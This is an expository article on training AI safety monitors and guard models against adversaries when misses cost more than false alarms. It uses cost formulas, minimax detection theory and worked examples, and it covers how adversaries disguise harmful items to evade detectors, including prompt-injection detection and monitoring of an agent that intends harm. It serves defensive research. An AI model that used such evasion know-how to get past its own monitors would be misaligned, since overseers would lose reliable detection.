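# Adversarial training of detectors when misses cost more than false alarms

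## Misses, false alarms and adversarial training

In AI safety, a monitor is a system that checks the inputs, outputs or actions of an AI model and flags those it classifies as harmful. Many monitors are language models, usually called guard models, that label a prompt or response safe or unsafe. A monitor errs when it misses a harmful item or raises a false alarm over a harmless one.

Developers often train monitors against an adversary, which is a person or program that searches for inputs the monitor gets wrong, so that the next version gets them right. Such training needs a rule for how much misses and false alarms each count. The simplest rule counts both the same, which tends to pull the two error rates toward each other. Safety work often needs very few misses and can tolerate more false alarms to get there. How strongly training should favor avoiding misses depends on how much harm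 a false alarm does. That question needs to be stated carefully, because "counting both mistakes the same" can mean two very different things.

### The two error rates

Most monitors give each item a score and flag every item that scores at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones.

Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, work through a classifier tested on 100 items. With "positive" read as "harmful", their counts look like this:

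| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 15 | 5 (misses) | 20 |
| Harmless | 30 (false alarms) | 50 | 80 |

The miss rate, or false negative rate (FNR), is the share of harmful items that get through (5 of 20, or 25%). The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate (FPR), is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags (30 of 80, or 37.5%). The two rates have different denominators. Prevalence, written π, is the share of all items that are harmful, here 20%.

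Plain accuracy is the share of all items the monitor gets right, 65% in this table. A monitor that never flags anything would score 80% on the same items, and its score would rise as harmful items became rarer. Provost and Fawcett point out in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* that when one class outnumbers the other 999 to 1, always guessing the common class is right 99.9% of the time. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the detection rate on harmful items (75% here) and the pass rate on harmless ones (62.5%), which gives 68.75%. A monitor that never flags anything gets 50%, as does one that flags everything.

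All of these numbers describe a monitor at one threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, from the one where the monitor never flags to the one where it always does. Changing the threshold only moves the monitor to another point on this curve. A training method that appears to reduce misses may have done the same, or it may have changed the curve itself.

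### The cost of a mistake

To choose between points on the curve, someone has to put a price on each mistake. Let c_M be the cost of one miss and c_F the cost of one false alarm. Provost and Fawcett give the expected cost per item, which in these symbols is

π·c_M·FNR + (1−π)·c_F·FPR

The first term is the chance that an item is harmful, times the chance that the monitor misses it, times the cost of a miss, c_M. The second is the chance that an item is harmless, times the chance that the monitor flags it, times the cost of a false alarm, c_F. The choice of monitor depends on the two costs only through their ratio, c_M divided by c_F.

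Lombardo and colleagues set that ratio at 9 to 1 in their example. The monitor in the table then costs 0.2·9·0.25 + 0.8·1·0.375 = 0.75 per item, which is far less than never flagging (1.80) but only slightly less than flagging everything (0.80). With the same counts, the monitor is worth having only when a miss costs between 2 and 10 times as much as a false alarm. Below that range, never flagging costs less than using the monitor, and above it, flagging everything does.

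These figures are for typical items, and the harm from a real mistake can be very different. For example, missing an insult and missing a set of instructions for a weapon both count as misses. The formula still works with average harms as long as the monitor's mistakes are not concentrated on the items where they do the most harm, which is a strong assumption when an adversary chooses the items.

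### Equal rates are not equal items

Even when a miss and a false alarm cost the same, the formula weights their rates differently if one class is more common, because it multiplies each rate by its class's share of the items. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests speaker recognition systems, which must detect whether a particular person is talking in a recording. The NIST (2024) evaluation plan assigns both errors a cost of 1 and assumes that the target speaker is present 1% of the time, so the score becomes the miss rate plus 99 times the false-alarm rate. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the multiplier is 199.

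Balanced accuracy, by contrast, gives the miss rate and the false-alarm rate equal weight, so it weights individual errors unequally. *A study on cost behaviors of binary classification measures in class-imbalanced problems* (Hu and Dong, 2014) derives weights of 1/π for a miss and 1/(1−π) for a false alarm, where π is the prevalence. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) gets the same result up to a constant factor. A miss therefore counts (1−π)/π times as much as a false alarm, which is 4 times as much at a prevalence of 20% and 9,999 times as much at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000.

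Counts make the last figure easier to believe. Out of a million items, 100 are harmful. Cutting the miss rate by one percentage point catches one more of them, while raising the false-alarm rate by one point flags 9,999 more of the 999,900 harmless items. Balanced accuracy stays the same when a detector makes both changes.

Prevalences like this do occur. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.01% of messages to ChatGPT, or 1 in 10,000, and 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The implied weight of a miss relative to a false alarm therefore depends on whether a monitor scores messages (9,999 to 1) or users (roughly 1,430 to 1).

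An objective that weights the miss rate and the false-alarm rate equally, as balanced accuracy does, can be too lenient or too strict on misses, depending on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, if one miss is as bad as a million false alarms, the miss rate should get about 100 times the weight of the false-alarm rate, so balanced accuracy is far too lenient. If one miss is only as bad as a thousand false alarms, the miss rate should get about a tenth of the weight, and balanced accuracy already produces too many flags.

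Hu and Dong regard the built-in weights as a virtue, since a mistake on the rare class should count for more than a mistake on the common one. Often it should, but the figure of 9,999 follows from the prevalence, not from anyone's choice, and would change if the traffic changed. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) lists as a weakness of balanced accuracy that users cannot specify how severe each error is, which makes the metric unsuitable for weighing costs against benefits. Lombardo and colleagues make a related point about data, that correcting for a rare class as an end in itself can move a classifier away from the lowest total cost.

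Balanced accuracy can also hide differences that matter a great deal in use. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026) reports a content-moderation test with 934 risky and 566 benign examples. Without external experience, the moderator missed 4.3% of the risky examples and flagged 6.4% of the benign ones. In a setting the paper labels "global compact", it missed 5.3% and flagged 5.2%. Balanced accuracy was 94.7% both times. At those rates, on a million items of which 100 are harmful, the first setting would catch one more harmful item than the second and raise about 12,000 more false alarms. An operator needs to know whether catching that extra item justifies the extra false alarms, but the question hardly comes up on a test set where 62% of the examples are harmful.

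By the same arithmetic, the best operating point on the ROC curve for given costs is where the curve's slope equals (1−π)·c_F divided by π·c_M. This slope is the number of points of detection that one extra point of false alarms must add to be worthwhile. Provost and Fawcett take a case with five harmless items to every harmful one. With equal costs the slope is 5, so each extra point of false alarms must add five points of detection. If a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, the slope falls to 1/5, so a fifth of a point is enough. For balanced accuracy the slope is always 1, whatever the prevalence.

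Cost ratios in the literature are easy to misread. The same paper also gives a shorter formula, which multiplies each error rate by a cost and leaves out prevalence, and remarks that most published work on unequal costs uses something like it. A "9 to 1" in the short formula is a weight on the miss rate relative to the false alarm rate. At a prevalence of 20%, it is equivalent to a cost ratio of 36 to 1 between a single miss and a single false alarm.

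### The adversarial training loop

Ordinary training minimizes a monitor's average loss, a number that measures how wrong its scores are, over a fixed set of examples. Adversarial training replaces the fixed examples with ones chosen to be hard for the current model. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as two nested problems:

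min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input, y for its correct label and L for the loss. E is the average over the data, and S is the set of changes δ that the adversary may make. The inner maximization finds, for each input, the allowed change that makes the model most wrong. The outer minimization adjusts θ to lower the loss on these changed inputs. The search then repeats on the updated model.

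Mądry and colleagues worked with images, where S can be the set of tiny adjustments to every pixel. Their search starts near the original image and repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss, pulling the image back whenever the total change falls outside S. If the loss stays small for every change in S, no allowed attack fools the model. This guarantee covers only attacks in S, and it holds only if the search finds the worst of them.

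Text has no obvious equivalent of a tiny pixel change, so the adversary for a guard model usually writes or rewrites whole passages. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes adversarial training more loosely, as finding inputs on which the model does especially poorly and then training on them, which fits this case better.

### Symmetric and one-sided objectives

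An objective is symmetric when a miss and a false alarm of the same size give the adversary the same reward and the detector the same penalty. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses such an objective. A generator takes a text already labeled safe or unsafe and rewrites it in a chosen language, keeping the label. The generator's reward is the guard model's log loss on the rewrite, −log p(y | x̃), where p(y | x̃) is the probability the guard model gives to the correct label y for the rewritten text x̃. The guard model trains to minimize the same loss.

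Suppose the guard model gives an unsafe text only a 10% chance of being unsafe. The loss is −log 0.1, about 2.3. If it gives a safe text a 90% chance of being unsafe, the correct label again gets 10%, so the loss is the same. The miss and the false alarm therefore count equally in training both the generator and the guard model.

In practice, the generator produces several rewrites of each text, and only those that the guard model misclassifies join the training data. The generator is then trained to prefer its successful rewrites to its failed ones, and the guard model is retrained from scratch on the enlarged set. No step in this loop distinguishes misses from false alarms. But other things equal, the class in which the guard model errs more often will contribute more new examples, so training will concentrate on that class. This is the intuition for why symmetric games tend to even out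 the two error rates.

Symmetric training gives each miss and each false alarm in the training data equal weight, but that data rarely has the same share of harmful items as real traffic. If half the training set is harmful, weighting items equally is the same as weighting the miss rate and the false alarm rate equally. If the resulting monitor is then used, with its threshold unchanged, on traffic where 1 item in 10,000 is harmful, its training has in effect weighted one miss as heavily as 9,999 false alarms.

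Deng and colleagues had a sensible reason to use a symmetric adversary. They wanted more examples of harmless text on sensitive subjects, which an adversary that searches only for misses would never supply. Guard models trained on few such examples learn shortcuts and raise false alarms.

The adversary can also be designed to look for only one kind of error. Ziegler and colleagues built a classifier to catch story continuations in which someone gets hurt, and hired contractors to attack it. The contractors could submit a passage only if they believed it contained an injury and the classifier scored it as very unlikely to contain one, so the interface collected only suspected misses.

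### When more false alarms are worth it

The argument for making a detector flag more readily is that a false alarm is often easier to correct than a miss. Ziegler and colleagues consider settings where a single failure could be catastrophic, so a miss may be impossible to correct. A flag often leads only to a second look by a person or a more expensive model, which can release the item if it was harmless. When harm is rare, some false alarms are unavoidable anyway. OpenAI compares its detection problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

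This argument fails when taken to its limit, though. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn to refuse harmful requests by playing against an attacker. If the objective rewards safety alone, refusing every request is an optimal strategy, but it makes the model useless. Similarly, a monitor with a threshold of zero has no misses but a false-alarm rate of 100%.

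Real detectors can come close to that. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested two published detectors, built from the same base model, for prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text for a model to read. The ProtectAI detector flagged only 4.2% of harmless items, but it caught none of the harmful requests and 8% of the indirect injections. The Deepset detector caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless items, a rate the paper calls unusable. In traffic with one attack per 10,000 items, it would raise about 8,250 false alarms for every attack it caught. Its balanced accuracy would still be 58.7%, compared with 50% for having no detector.

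Whether 8,250 false alarms are too many for one caught attack depends on the attack and on who deals with the flags. They may not be too many if an automatic check clears each one in a second, but they almost certainly are if each one blocks a customer or takes ten minutes of a reviewer's day. c_F also changes as flags accumulate. Once there are more than the reviewers can read, true alarms wait in the same queue as false ones, and some of the harm that the monitor caught happens anyway.

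## Theory of why symmetric adversarial games balance the two errors

Detection theory has an exact version of the intuition that symmetric training evens out the two error rates. In this version, a developer sets a detector's threshold and an adversary decides what share of the items will be harmful. *Classical Detection and Estimation Theory* (Van Trees, 2001) shows that the two errors end up equally costly when the adversary picks the share that makes the detector perform as badly as possible. The proof relies on the adversary's control over the mix of items, which many adversaries in practice do not have.

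### Why the two costs end up equal

The developer's expected cost per item is again π·c_M·FNR + (1−π)·c_F·FPR. Once the developer has fixed the threshold, FNR and FPR are constants, so the expected cost is linear in π. It goes from c_F·FPR at π = 0, where every item is harmless, to c_M·FNR at π = 1, where every item is harmful. A linear function is highest at an endpoint, so the adversary sends only harmful items if c_M·FNR is larger and only harmless items if c_F·FPR is larger. The developer's expected cost is therefore max(c_M·FNR, c_F·FPR).

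The developer's best threshold is therefore the one that makes the larger cost as small as possible. If misses are costlier, lowering the threshold a little reduces them, and the worst case improves. If false alarms are costlier, raising the threshold does the same. Neither move helps only when

c_M·FNR = c_F·FPR

Van Trees calls this the minimax equation because it picks out the option whose worst case is least bad. If scores vary continuously, some threshold satisfies it. A very low threshold gives no misses and a false-alarm rate of 100%, and a very high one gives the reverse, so the two costs must be equal at some threshold in between. *Design of Data-Driven Mathematical Laws for Optimal Statistical Classification Systems* (2016) calls the resulting detector an equalizer rule.

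The game always equalizes each error's rate multiplied by its cost, so the error rates are equal (FNR = FPR) only when a miss and a false alarm cost the same. If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the false-alarm rate must be 100 times the miss rate. Prevalence does not appear in the equation because the adversary controls it.

The derivation assumes that correct decisions incur no loss. Suppose instead that investigating a real attack takes a reviewer a day, while clearing a false alarm takes ten minutes. A harmful item then causes a larger loss than a harmless one, even when the detector catches it. The adversary therefore sends only harmful items, the developer flags everything, and the game no longer balances the two errors.

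If the adversary's reward is the detector's log loss, as in the guard-model game of Deng and colleagues, and the adversary controls the mix of the two classes, it equalizes the average log loss on them. The error rates on the two classes may still differ, since a few confident mistakes can produce the same average loss as many low-confidence ones.

Some guard models output only "safe" or "unsafe", so there is no threshold to adjust. Makowski and Narayan (2016) point out in *An Introduction to Estimation and Detection Theory* that the minimax problem may then have no solution unless the detector can randomize. For example, the monitor tabulated earlier has a miss rate of 25% and a false-alarm rate of 37.5%. If its operator ignores one flag in nine at random, both rates become exactly one third. When the two errors are weighted equally, this lowers the worst case from 37.5% to 33.3%, even though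 the operator is discarding information.

### The least favorable prevalence

The answer is the same if the adversary moves first, announcing π before the developer picks the best threshold for it. Makowski and Narayan study how the developer's lowest possible loss depends on π. This loss is zero at π = 0, where every item is harmless and the developer flags nothing, and at π = 1, where every item is harmful and the developer flags everything. In between, the developer has to make some mistakes, and the loss rises to a peak. The value of π at the peak is the least favorable prevalence, the mix of items on which the best detector does worst.

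Each threshold has its own straight cost line, and the curve of lowest costs runs along the bottom edge of all these lines, so it is concave (it bends downward throughout). The line for the best threshold at a given π touches the curve at that π, as *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) also notes. At a smooth peak, the touching line is flat, so it has the same height at both ends, which is the minimax equation again.

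The flat line also makes the minimax detector attractive, because its expected cost is the same whatever the true prevalence. Purdue University's *Session 19*, a set of lecture notes on radar detection, describes an opponent who knows which detector the designer would use at each prevalence and can choose the prevalence. If the designer prepares for the least favorable prevalence, the expected cost never exceeds its value at the peak. Any other threshold does better at some prevalences and worse at others.

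*Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* explains why the same method does not carry over directly to a dispute about c_M and c_F, where it would mean preparing for the least favorable costs. The shares of harmful and harmless items must add up to one, so raising one lowers the other. The concave curve is lost when the costs vary instead, because they have no such constraint.

### A worked example

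Suppose the scores of harmless items follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and the scores of harmful items follow N(3,1). Let Φ(z) be the probability that an N(0,1) variable falls below z. At threshold t, the miss rate is Φ(t−3) and the false-alarm rate is 1 − Φ(t).

With equal costs, the miss and false-alarm rates are both 6.7% at t = 1.5, halfway between the means, and the least favorable prevalence is 50%. At a cost ratio of 100, the equation becomes 100·Φ(t−3) = 1 − Φ(t), which gives t ≈ 0.32. The miss rate falls by roughly 95%, to about 0.37%, while the false-alarm rate rises more than fivefold, to about 37%.

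To find the least favorable prevalence at the new threshold, take the ratio of the harmful density to the harmless density at t. Van Trees shows that this ratio equals the slope of the ROC curve. Setting it equal to the slope at the best operating point, (1−π)·c_F divided by π·c_M, gives for these scores

t = 1.5 + ⅓·ln[(1−π)·c_F / (π·c_M)]

At t = 0.32 and a cost ratio of 100, the share of harmful items, π, is about 25%. The adversary has responded to the heavier penalty on misses by sending more harmless items, on which the detector now makes most of its mistakes. If the share had stayed at 50%, the same cost ratio would have lowered the threshold further, to −0.04, and raised the false-alarm rate further, to 51%.

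A detector designed for the worst mix can do very badly if that mix never arrives. If 1 item in 10,000 is harmful and a miss is still as bad as 100 false alarms, the minimax detector's expected loss is equivalent to 0.37 false alarms per item. The figure is 0.006 for the best threshold and 0.01 for never flagging anything, so the minimax detector is about 37 times worse than having no detector. Its threshold of 0.32 would be the best choice at that prevalence only if one miss were as bad as about 340,000 false alarms.

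The value of guarding against a case where a quarter of the items are harmful depends on whether anyone can bring that case about. A few attackers on a public chatbot cannot, because ordinary users send millions of other messages. The game is a closer model of a monitor that watches a single AI agent, since an agent that intends harm largely decides how many of its actions are harmful.

### When the class mix is fixed

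Most adversarial training gives the adversary less power than this. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) describes a general game in which an adversary incurs a penalty for making the clean data harder to classify. The penalty determines which attacks are possible. In the usual version of adversarial training, the adversary can alter an item but not its label, so harmful items stay harmful and the class proportions stay the same as in the training data.

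The minimax equation then no longer applies. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the two error rates, with weights π·c_M and (1−π)·c_F that the adversary cannot change. For the same two score distributions, the best thresholds are:

| Share of harmful items | Cost ratio | Threshold | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 100 | −0.04 | 0.12% | 51% |
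| 10% | 1 | 2.23 | 22% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 100 | 0.70 | 1.1% | 24% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 4.57 | 94% | 0.0002% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 3.04 | 51% | 0.12% |

The two errors are equal only in the top row. In the bottom row, a developer who considers a miss 100 times worse than a false alarm should still miss half of the harmful items, because they are so rare that the extra false alarms from catching more would outweigh the benefit.

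Even the top row depends on the example's two distributions having the same spread. Equal spread makes the ROC curve symmetric about the diagonal where the two error rates are equal, as *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) explains. The curve therefore has a slope of 1 where it crosses that diagonal, which is the slope that equal weights require. An asymmetric curve would have that slope there only by coincidence.

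Harmful items may well vary more than harmless ones, so suppose that their scores have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. An adversary who controls the mix would still force the two error rates to be equal, at 15.9% each, with the threshold at 1. Training on a fixed half-and-half mix that weights both errors equally puts the threshold at about 1.42, with 21% misses and 7.8% false alarms. The miss rate is then nearly three times the false alarm rate, even though the objective is symmetric.

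*DRoP* (2024), a paper on choosing which training examples to keep, derives the fixed mix of classes that makes the errors equal for two normal distributions. Each class's share of the data has to be proportional to its spread, which here means two thirds of the items must be harmful.

Deng and colleagues' game falls between the two cases. Their generator cannot change labels, but the training data drifts toward the class with more errors, which is a crude substitute for an adversary who sets the prevalence. Deng and colleagues also prove that the classifier's best response is to report the true probability of each label given the generator's current rewrites. A monitor that flags at a probability of 50% therefore makes the fewest errors on the generator's mix rather than on real traffic.

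### An adversary who controls only harmful items

Real attackers rarely control harmless items, and most have no interest in causing false alarms. The symmetric game rewards the adversary for false alarms as well as misses. A developer can program a training adversary to pursue both, but that is a feature of the training procedure and does little to describe real attackers.

Suppose the adversary can choose only the kind of attack, with the prevalence fixed and the false-alarm rate outside its control. The adversary picks the attack that the detector misses most often. The developer responds by catching more of that attack, usually while missing more of the others, until the attacks still in use have the same miss rate. This is the earlier equalizing argument, applied across attacks.

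For example, suppose a monitor has two checks, each for a different attack. Harmless items score N(0,1) on both checks, attack A scores N(3,1) on the first, and attack B scores N(2,1) on the second. Assume that each attack can trip only its own check and that no harmless item trips both. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor misses 9% of A and 36% of B, so every attacker uses B. If the developer instead allows 9% false alarms on the second check and 1% on the first, the monitor misses about 25% of each attack, and the total false-alarm rate is still 10%. Nothing in this game moves the total false-alarm rate toward the 25% miss rate. Prevalence and costs determine how many false alarms to accept, as they do when there is no adversary.

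A detector cannot always be made to perform equally well against different attacks. If both attacks have to pass the same threshold on the same score, the detector always responds more weakly to B, so the attacker still prefers B wherever the threshold is set.

A toy game in *Statistical Games* (Konczer, 2024) shows both kinds of equalizing. An adversary writes down two bits. In scenario A, both are 0. In scenario B, exactly one is 1, and the adversary chooses which. A guesser looks at one bit and names the scenario. At equilibrium, the adversary plays B two thirds of the time and puts the 1 in each position equally often. If the guesser sees a 1, they name B. If they see a 0, they name A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3.

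If B counts as harmful, the guesser's miss rate for each hiding place and its false-alarm rate are all one third. The least favorable prevalence of B is two thirds, even though both mistakes are equally bad. If the mix is instead fixed at half A and half B, A is twice as likely as B when the guesser sees a 0, so the guesser should always name A in that case. The miss rate then rises to 50% for both hiding places, so the two attacks still work equally well, but the false-alarm rate drops to zero and no longer matches the miss rate.

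### When harmful items look exactly like harmless ones

So far the adversary has had to work with fixed score distributions. A stronger adversary could make harmful items look more and more like harmless ones. The limiting case is the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns random noise into fake samples and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Kühl and Gottschalk (2026), in *Generative Adversarial Learning from Deterministic Processes*, write the discriminator's objective as the average of log ξ(x) over real samples and log(1 − ξ(x)) over fakes, with equal weight on each, where ξ(x) is a credibility score between 0 and 1.

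The best possible discriminator gives a sample the score f_real/(f_real + f_fake), where f_real and f_fake are the densities of real and fake samples at that point. If the generator imitates real samples perfectly, the densities are equal and every sample scores 1/2. If fake samples stand for harmful items and real samples for harmless ones, the ROC curve then lies on the chance line, where the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate, and the detector does no better than flagging items at random.

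Cost weights cannot fix a detector that is unable to tell the two kinds of item apart. If both errors have equal weight and an adversary controls the mix of items, the developer's best option is to flag half of all items at random, which gives 50% misses and 50% false alarms. If misses are weighted 100 times as heavily as false alarms, the best option is to flag about 99% of items at random, which gives about 1% misses and 99% false alarms. The miss rate is low only because the detector flags nearly everything. If the mix is fixed, the developer should flag either every item or none, whichever has the lower expected cost.

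The error rates approach this limit gradually. As the two means in the worked example move from 3 apart to 2, 1 and 0, the equal-cost error rates rise from 6.7% to 16%, 31% and 50%. With a cost ratio of 100, the false-alarm rate rises from 37% to 68%, 91% and 99%, but the miss rate stays at or below 1%, so a developer who watched only the miss rate would hardly notice that the adversary was winning.

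Harmful items must still do harm after they are disguised, a constraint that a GAN's fakes don't have. If an attacker rewrites a request for weapon instructions until it reads like a request for a cake recipe, the reply probably won't contain weapon instructions. This constraint keeps the ROC curve away from the chance line, but it is weak for dual-use questions, which a student and an attacker might ask in identical words.

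### Ideal games and finite training

These derivations identify the solution of an ideal game, assuming that the developer can find the best detector for any mix and that both sides know the true error rates. Kühl and Gottschalk say that they "ignore neural networks and gradient descent". Their bound on the generator's final error has terms for what the available generators and discriminators cannot represent and for having finitely many samples, but none for a training run that stops somewhere other than the solution.

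Choi and Seo (2025), in *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets*, train neural networks against an adversary who controls the class mix and encounter several of these gaps. The order of play can matter because the theorem that makes it irrelevant requires the loss to be convex in the model's parameters, which is not guaranteed for a neural network. Choi and Seo therefore solve the easier version, in which the adversary commits to a mix first. Large networks also fit their training data so closely that both error rates on it are near zero. The adversary then cannot tell which class the network classifies worse, so Choi and Seo set aside part of the data for the adversary.

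Small samples also make the measured miss rate unreliable. With 20 harmful examples and a true miss rate of 6.7%, its standard error is 5.6 percentage points, nearly as large as the rate. An adversary that adjusts the mix in proportion to such estimates may oscillate or settle on the wrong mix. Choi and Seo's adversary instead uses only the identity of the worst class or classes and moves the mix a fixed fraction of the way toward them.

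The mix provably stays near the least favorable one eventually, meaning that the best achievable cost there is close to the peak. For two classes, the gap is at most 8 times the step size if training finds the best classifier for every mix along the way. A step size of 0.01 allows a gap of up to 0.08, which is more than the entire cost of 0.067 in the equal-cost example.

The two error rates can differ even when the cost is only slightly below its peak, because the cost curve is nearly flat there. If the adversary in that example stops at 40% harmful items instead of 50%, the best detector's cost is 0.065, within 3% of the peak, but its miss rate is 8.6% and its false-alarm rate is 5.1%.

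## Theory of training with unequal costs

A developer who wants fewer misses can train a detector as if misses and false alarms were equally bad, then lower its threshold. They can instead weight misses more heavily during training, set a limit on the miss rate and have the weight adjusted during training to meet it, or change what the adversary may do and what it gains. The threshold, the weight and the limit can all produce the same detector under ideal conditions with a fixed mix of items, but adversarial training often breaks those conditions.

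### Moving the threshold

Suppose a detector gives an item a probability p of being harmful. Letting it through has an expected cost of p·c_M, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1−p)·c_F. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

p ≥ c_F / (c_F + c_M)

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives the probability threshold for flagging an input from a table of costs for every combination of decision and true class. The threshold is 50% when the costs are equal and 1/101, or about 1%, when a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. The detector needs no retraining, but its probabilities have to be accurate, as Ling and Sheng (2008) note in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*.

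Correct decisions can also have costs, and the rule subtracts each one from the cost of the error that the decision avoids. If a missed attack costs 100 days of work and investigating a caught one takes a day, c_M is 99 days. Subtracting that day barely moves the threshold here, though in the minimax game a cost like this could make the developer flag everything.

The threshold can vary from item to item. Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment of x dollars. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, refusing a legitimate one costs $20, approving a fraudulent one loses x dollars, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of x. The bank should refuse when the probability of fraud reaches (20 + 0.02x)/(40 + 1.02x), which is 15% for a $100 payment and 2% for a $10,000 one. A monitor could likewise have a lower threshold for weapon instructions than for insults.

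The rule needs the probability of harm in real traffic, and training data usually contains far more harmful items. Elkan shows how to correct for this. In terms of odds, p/(1−p), the correction is

real odds = training odds × [π/(1−π)] ÷ [π_train/(1−π_train)]

where π_train is the prevalence in the training data. For a detector trained on a half-and-half mix and used where 1 item in 10,000 is harmful, the correction divides the odds by 9,999. At a cost ratio of 100, an item should then be flagged only if the detector's original output is at least 99%.

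In the running example, where harmless scores follow N(0,1) and harmful ones follow N(3,1), forgetting the correction lowers the threshold from 3.04 to −0.04 and makes the expected cost about 80 times higher.

The correction leaves a detector's other errors in place. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that an error in the log odds is the same size before and after the correction, so odds that were double the true value stay double. Elkan also assumes that only the prevalence changes between training and use, and that the harmful and harmless classes each look the same in both. An adversary that rewrites training items breaks this assumption. If the rewrites are harder to classify than real traffic, the correction does not account for that, because it adjusts only for their number.

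### Weighting the loss

Costs can instead enter the training objective. Bach, Heckerman and Horvitz (2006), in *Considering Cost Asymmetry in Learning Classifiers*, multiply the loss on each class by the cost of getting that class wrong. Adding the adversary's inner maximization gives

min over θ of π·c_M·E_harmful[max over δ of L(θ, x+δ, harmful)] + (1−π)·c_F·E_harmless[max over δ of L(θ, x+δ, harmless)]

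where E_harmful and E_harmless are averages over the two classes.

If the adversary alters each item separately, as in Mądry and colleagues' image attacks, the loss weights don't directly affect its choices, because multiplying an item's loss by 100 does not change which alteration makes that loss largest. The weights affect only how the detector responds. But an adversary that has a limited number of attempts and is rewarded by the weighted loss will use more of its attempts to look for misses.

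Weighting and thresholding are equivalent when the detector can learn the true probabilities. Suppose training uses log loss and multiplies the loss on harmful items by w. The best output for an item whose true probability of harm is p is then

q = w·p / (w·p + 1 − p)

With w = 100, q reaches 50% when p reaches 1/101, which is also the threshold for flagging under the cost rule. Developers should therefore not apply both adjustments in full. A detector trained with a weight of 100 and used with a threshold of 1/101 behaves as if a miss were as bad as 10,000 false alarms. In the running example with the half-and-half mix, its threshold would be −1.57, and it would flag 94% of harmless items.

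Changing the number of harmful or harmless examples can replace the weights. Elkan proves that, for a learner that flags at 50%, multiplying the number of harmless examples by c_F/c_M moves the effective threshold to c_F/(c_F+c_M). At a cost ratio of 100, that means keeping 1 harmless example in 100. The detector might have learned to avoid false alarms from the deleted examples, so explicit weights waste less data. Another option is to duplicate harmful examples, but Ling and Sheng cite research in which this led to overfitting.

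Elkan recommends training on the data as given and setting the decision threshold afterwards. His argument rests on two older methods, naive Bayes classifiers and decision trees, where rebalancing the classes made little difference. Weighting the training examples can also lose its effect in large neural networks, but there the reason is that the networks can fit all the examples.

### Limiting the miss rate

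Operators may find it easier to say how many misses they can accept than what one miss costs. They can then set a limit α and solve

minimize FPR subject to FNR ≤ α

This is a Neyman–Pearson constraint, named after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, whose 1933 paper studied tests that minimize one error rate while keeping the other below a limit. The classical version limits false alarms, as does PRPO, a method for training guard models. Limiting misses instead just swaps the roles of the two classes.

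A standard way to solve the problem is dual ascent, which turns the limit into a weight, λ, and adjusts it during training. For the current λ, the developer trains the detector to minimize FPR + λ·(FNR − α). The developer then measures the miss rate and updates

λ ← max(0, λ + η(FNR − α))

where η is the step size. If the detector misses too much, λ rises and the next round of training puts more weight on misses. If it misses less than the limit allows, λ falls. The process settles where the miss rate equals α, or at λ = 0 if the limit makes no difference.

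In the running example, a miss limit of 0.1% requires Φ(t−3) = 0.001, so the threshold t is about −0.09 and the false-alarm rate about 54%. At the solution, a small change in t must leave FPR + λ·FNR unchanged, which gives

λ = e^(4.5 − 3t) ≈ 118

At this point, cutting the miss rate by another hundredth of a percentage point would add about 1.2 points of false alarms. The limit therefore implies that the miss rate matters 118 times as much as the false-alarm rate. To get the implied cost ratio between one miss and one false alarm, multiply λ by (1−π)/π:

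| Miss limit | Threshold | False-alarm rate | λ | Implied cost ratio if 1 item in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.36 | 8.8% | 1.5 | 15,000 |
| 1% | 0.67 | 25% | 12 | 119,000 |
| 0.1% | −0.09 | 54% | 118 | 1.2 million |
| 0.01% | −0.72 | 76% | 778 | 7.8 million |

At that prevalence, a limit of 0.1% makes sense only if one miss is at least as bad as about 1.2 million false alarms, even though the limit sounds modest. Developers who choose a limit should check whether they would have chosen the weight λ that training returns.

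Finding λ can be slow. In the example, suppose λ starts at 1 and the step size is 1,000. The first update raises λ to 67, but the second adds less than 1 because the miss rate has already fallen to 0.19%. Reaching 115 takes roughly 250 more updates. The measured miss rate is also noisy, since a detector exactly at the limit averages only one miss per 1,000 harmful items. Verifying that a detector meets such a limit is a separate measurement problem.

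Dual ascent can also fail to converge. Suppose that at some value of λ, one detector with a 0.05% miss rate and another with a 2% miss rate are equally good, and no detector in between is better. Then no single weight produces a miss rate of 0.1%, and λ moves back and forth as training switches between the two. Bach and colleagues point out that choosing randomly between two classifiers can achieve any pair of error rates on the straight line between theirs. Here, using the stricter detector about 97% of the time would meet the 0.1% limit exactly.

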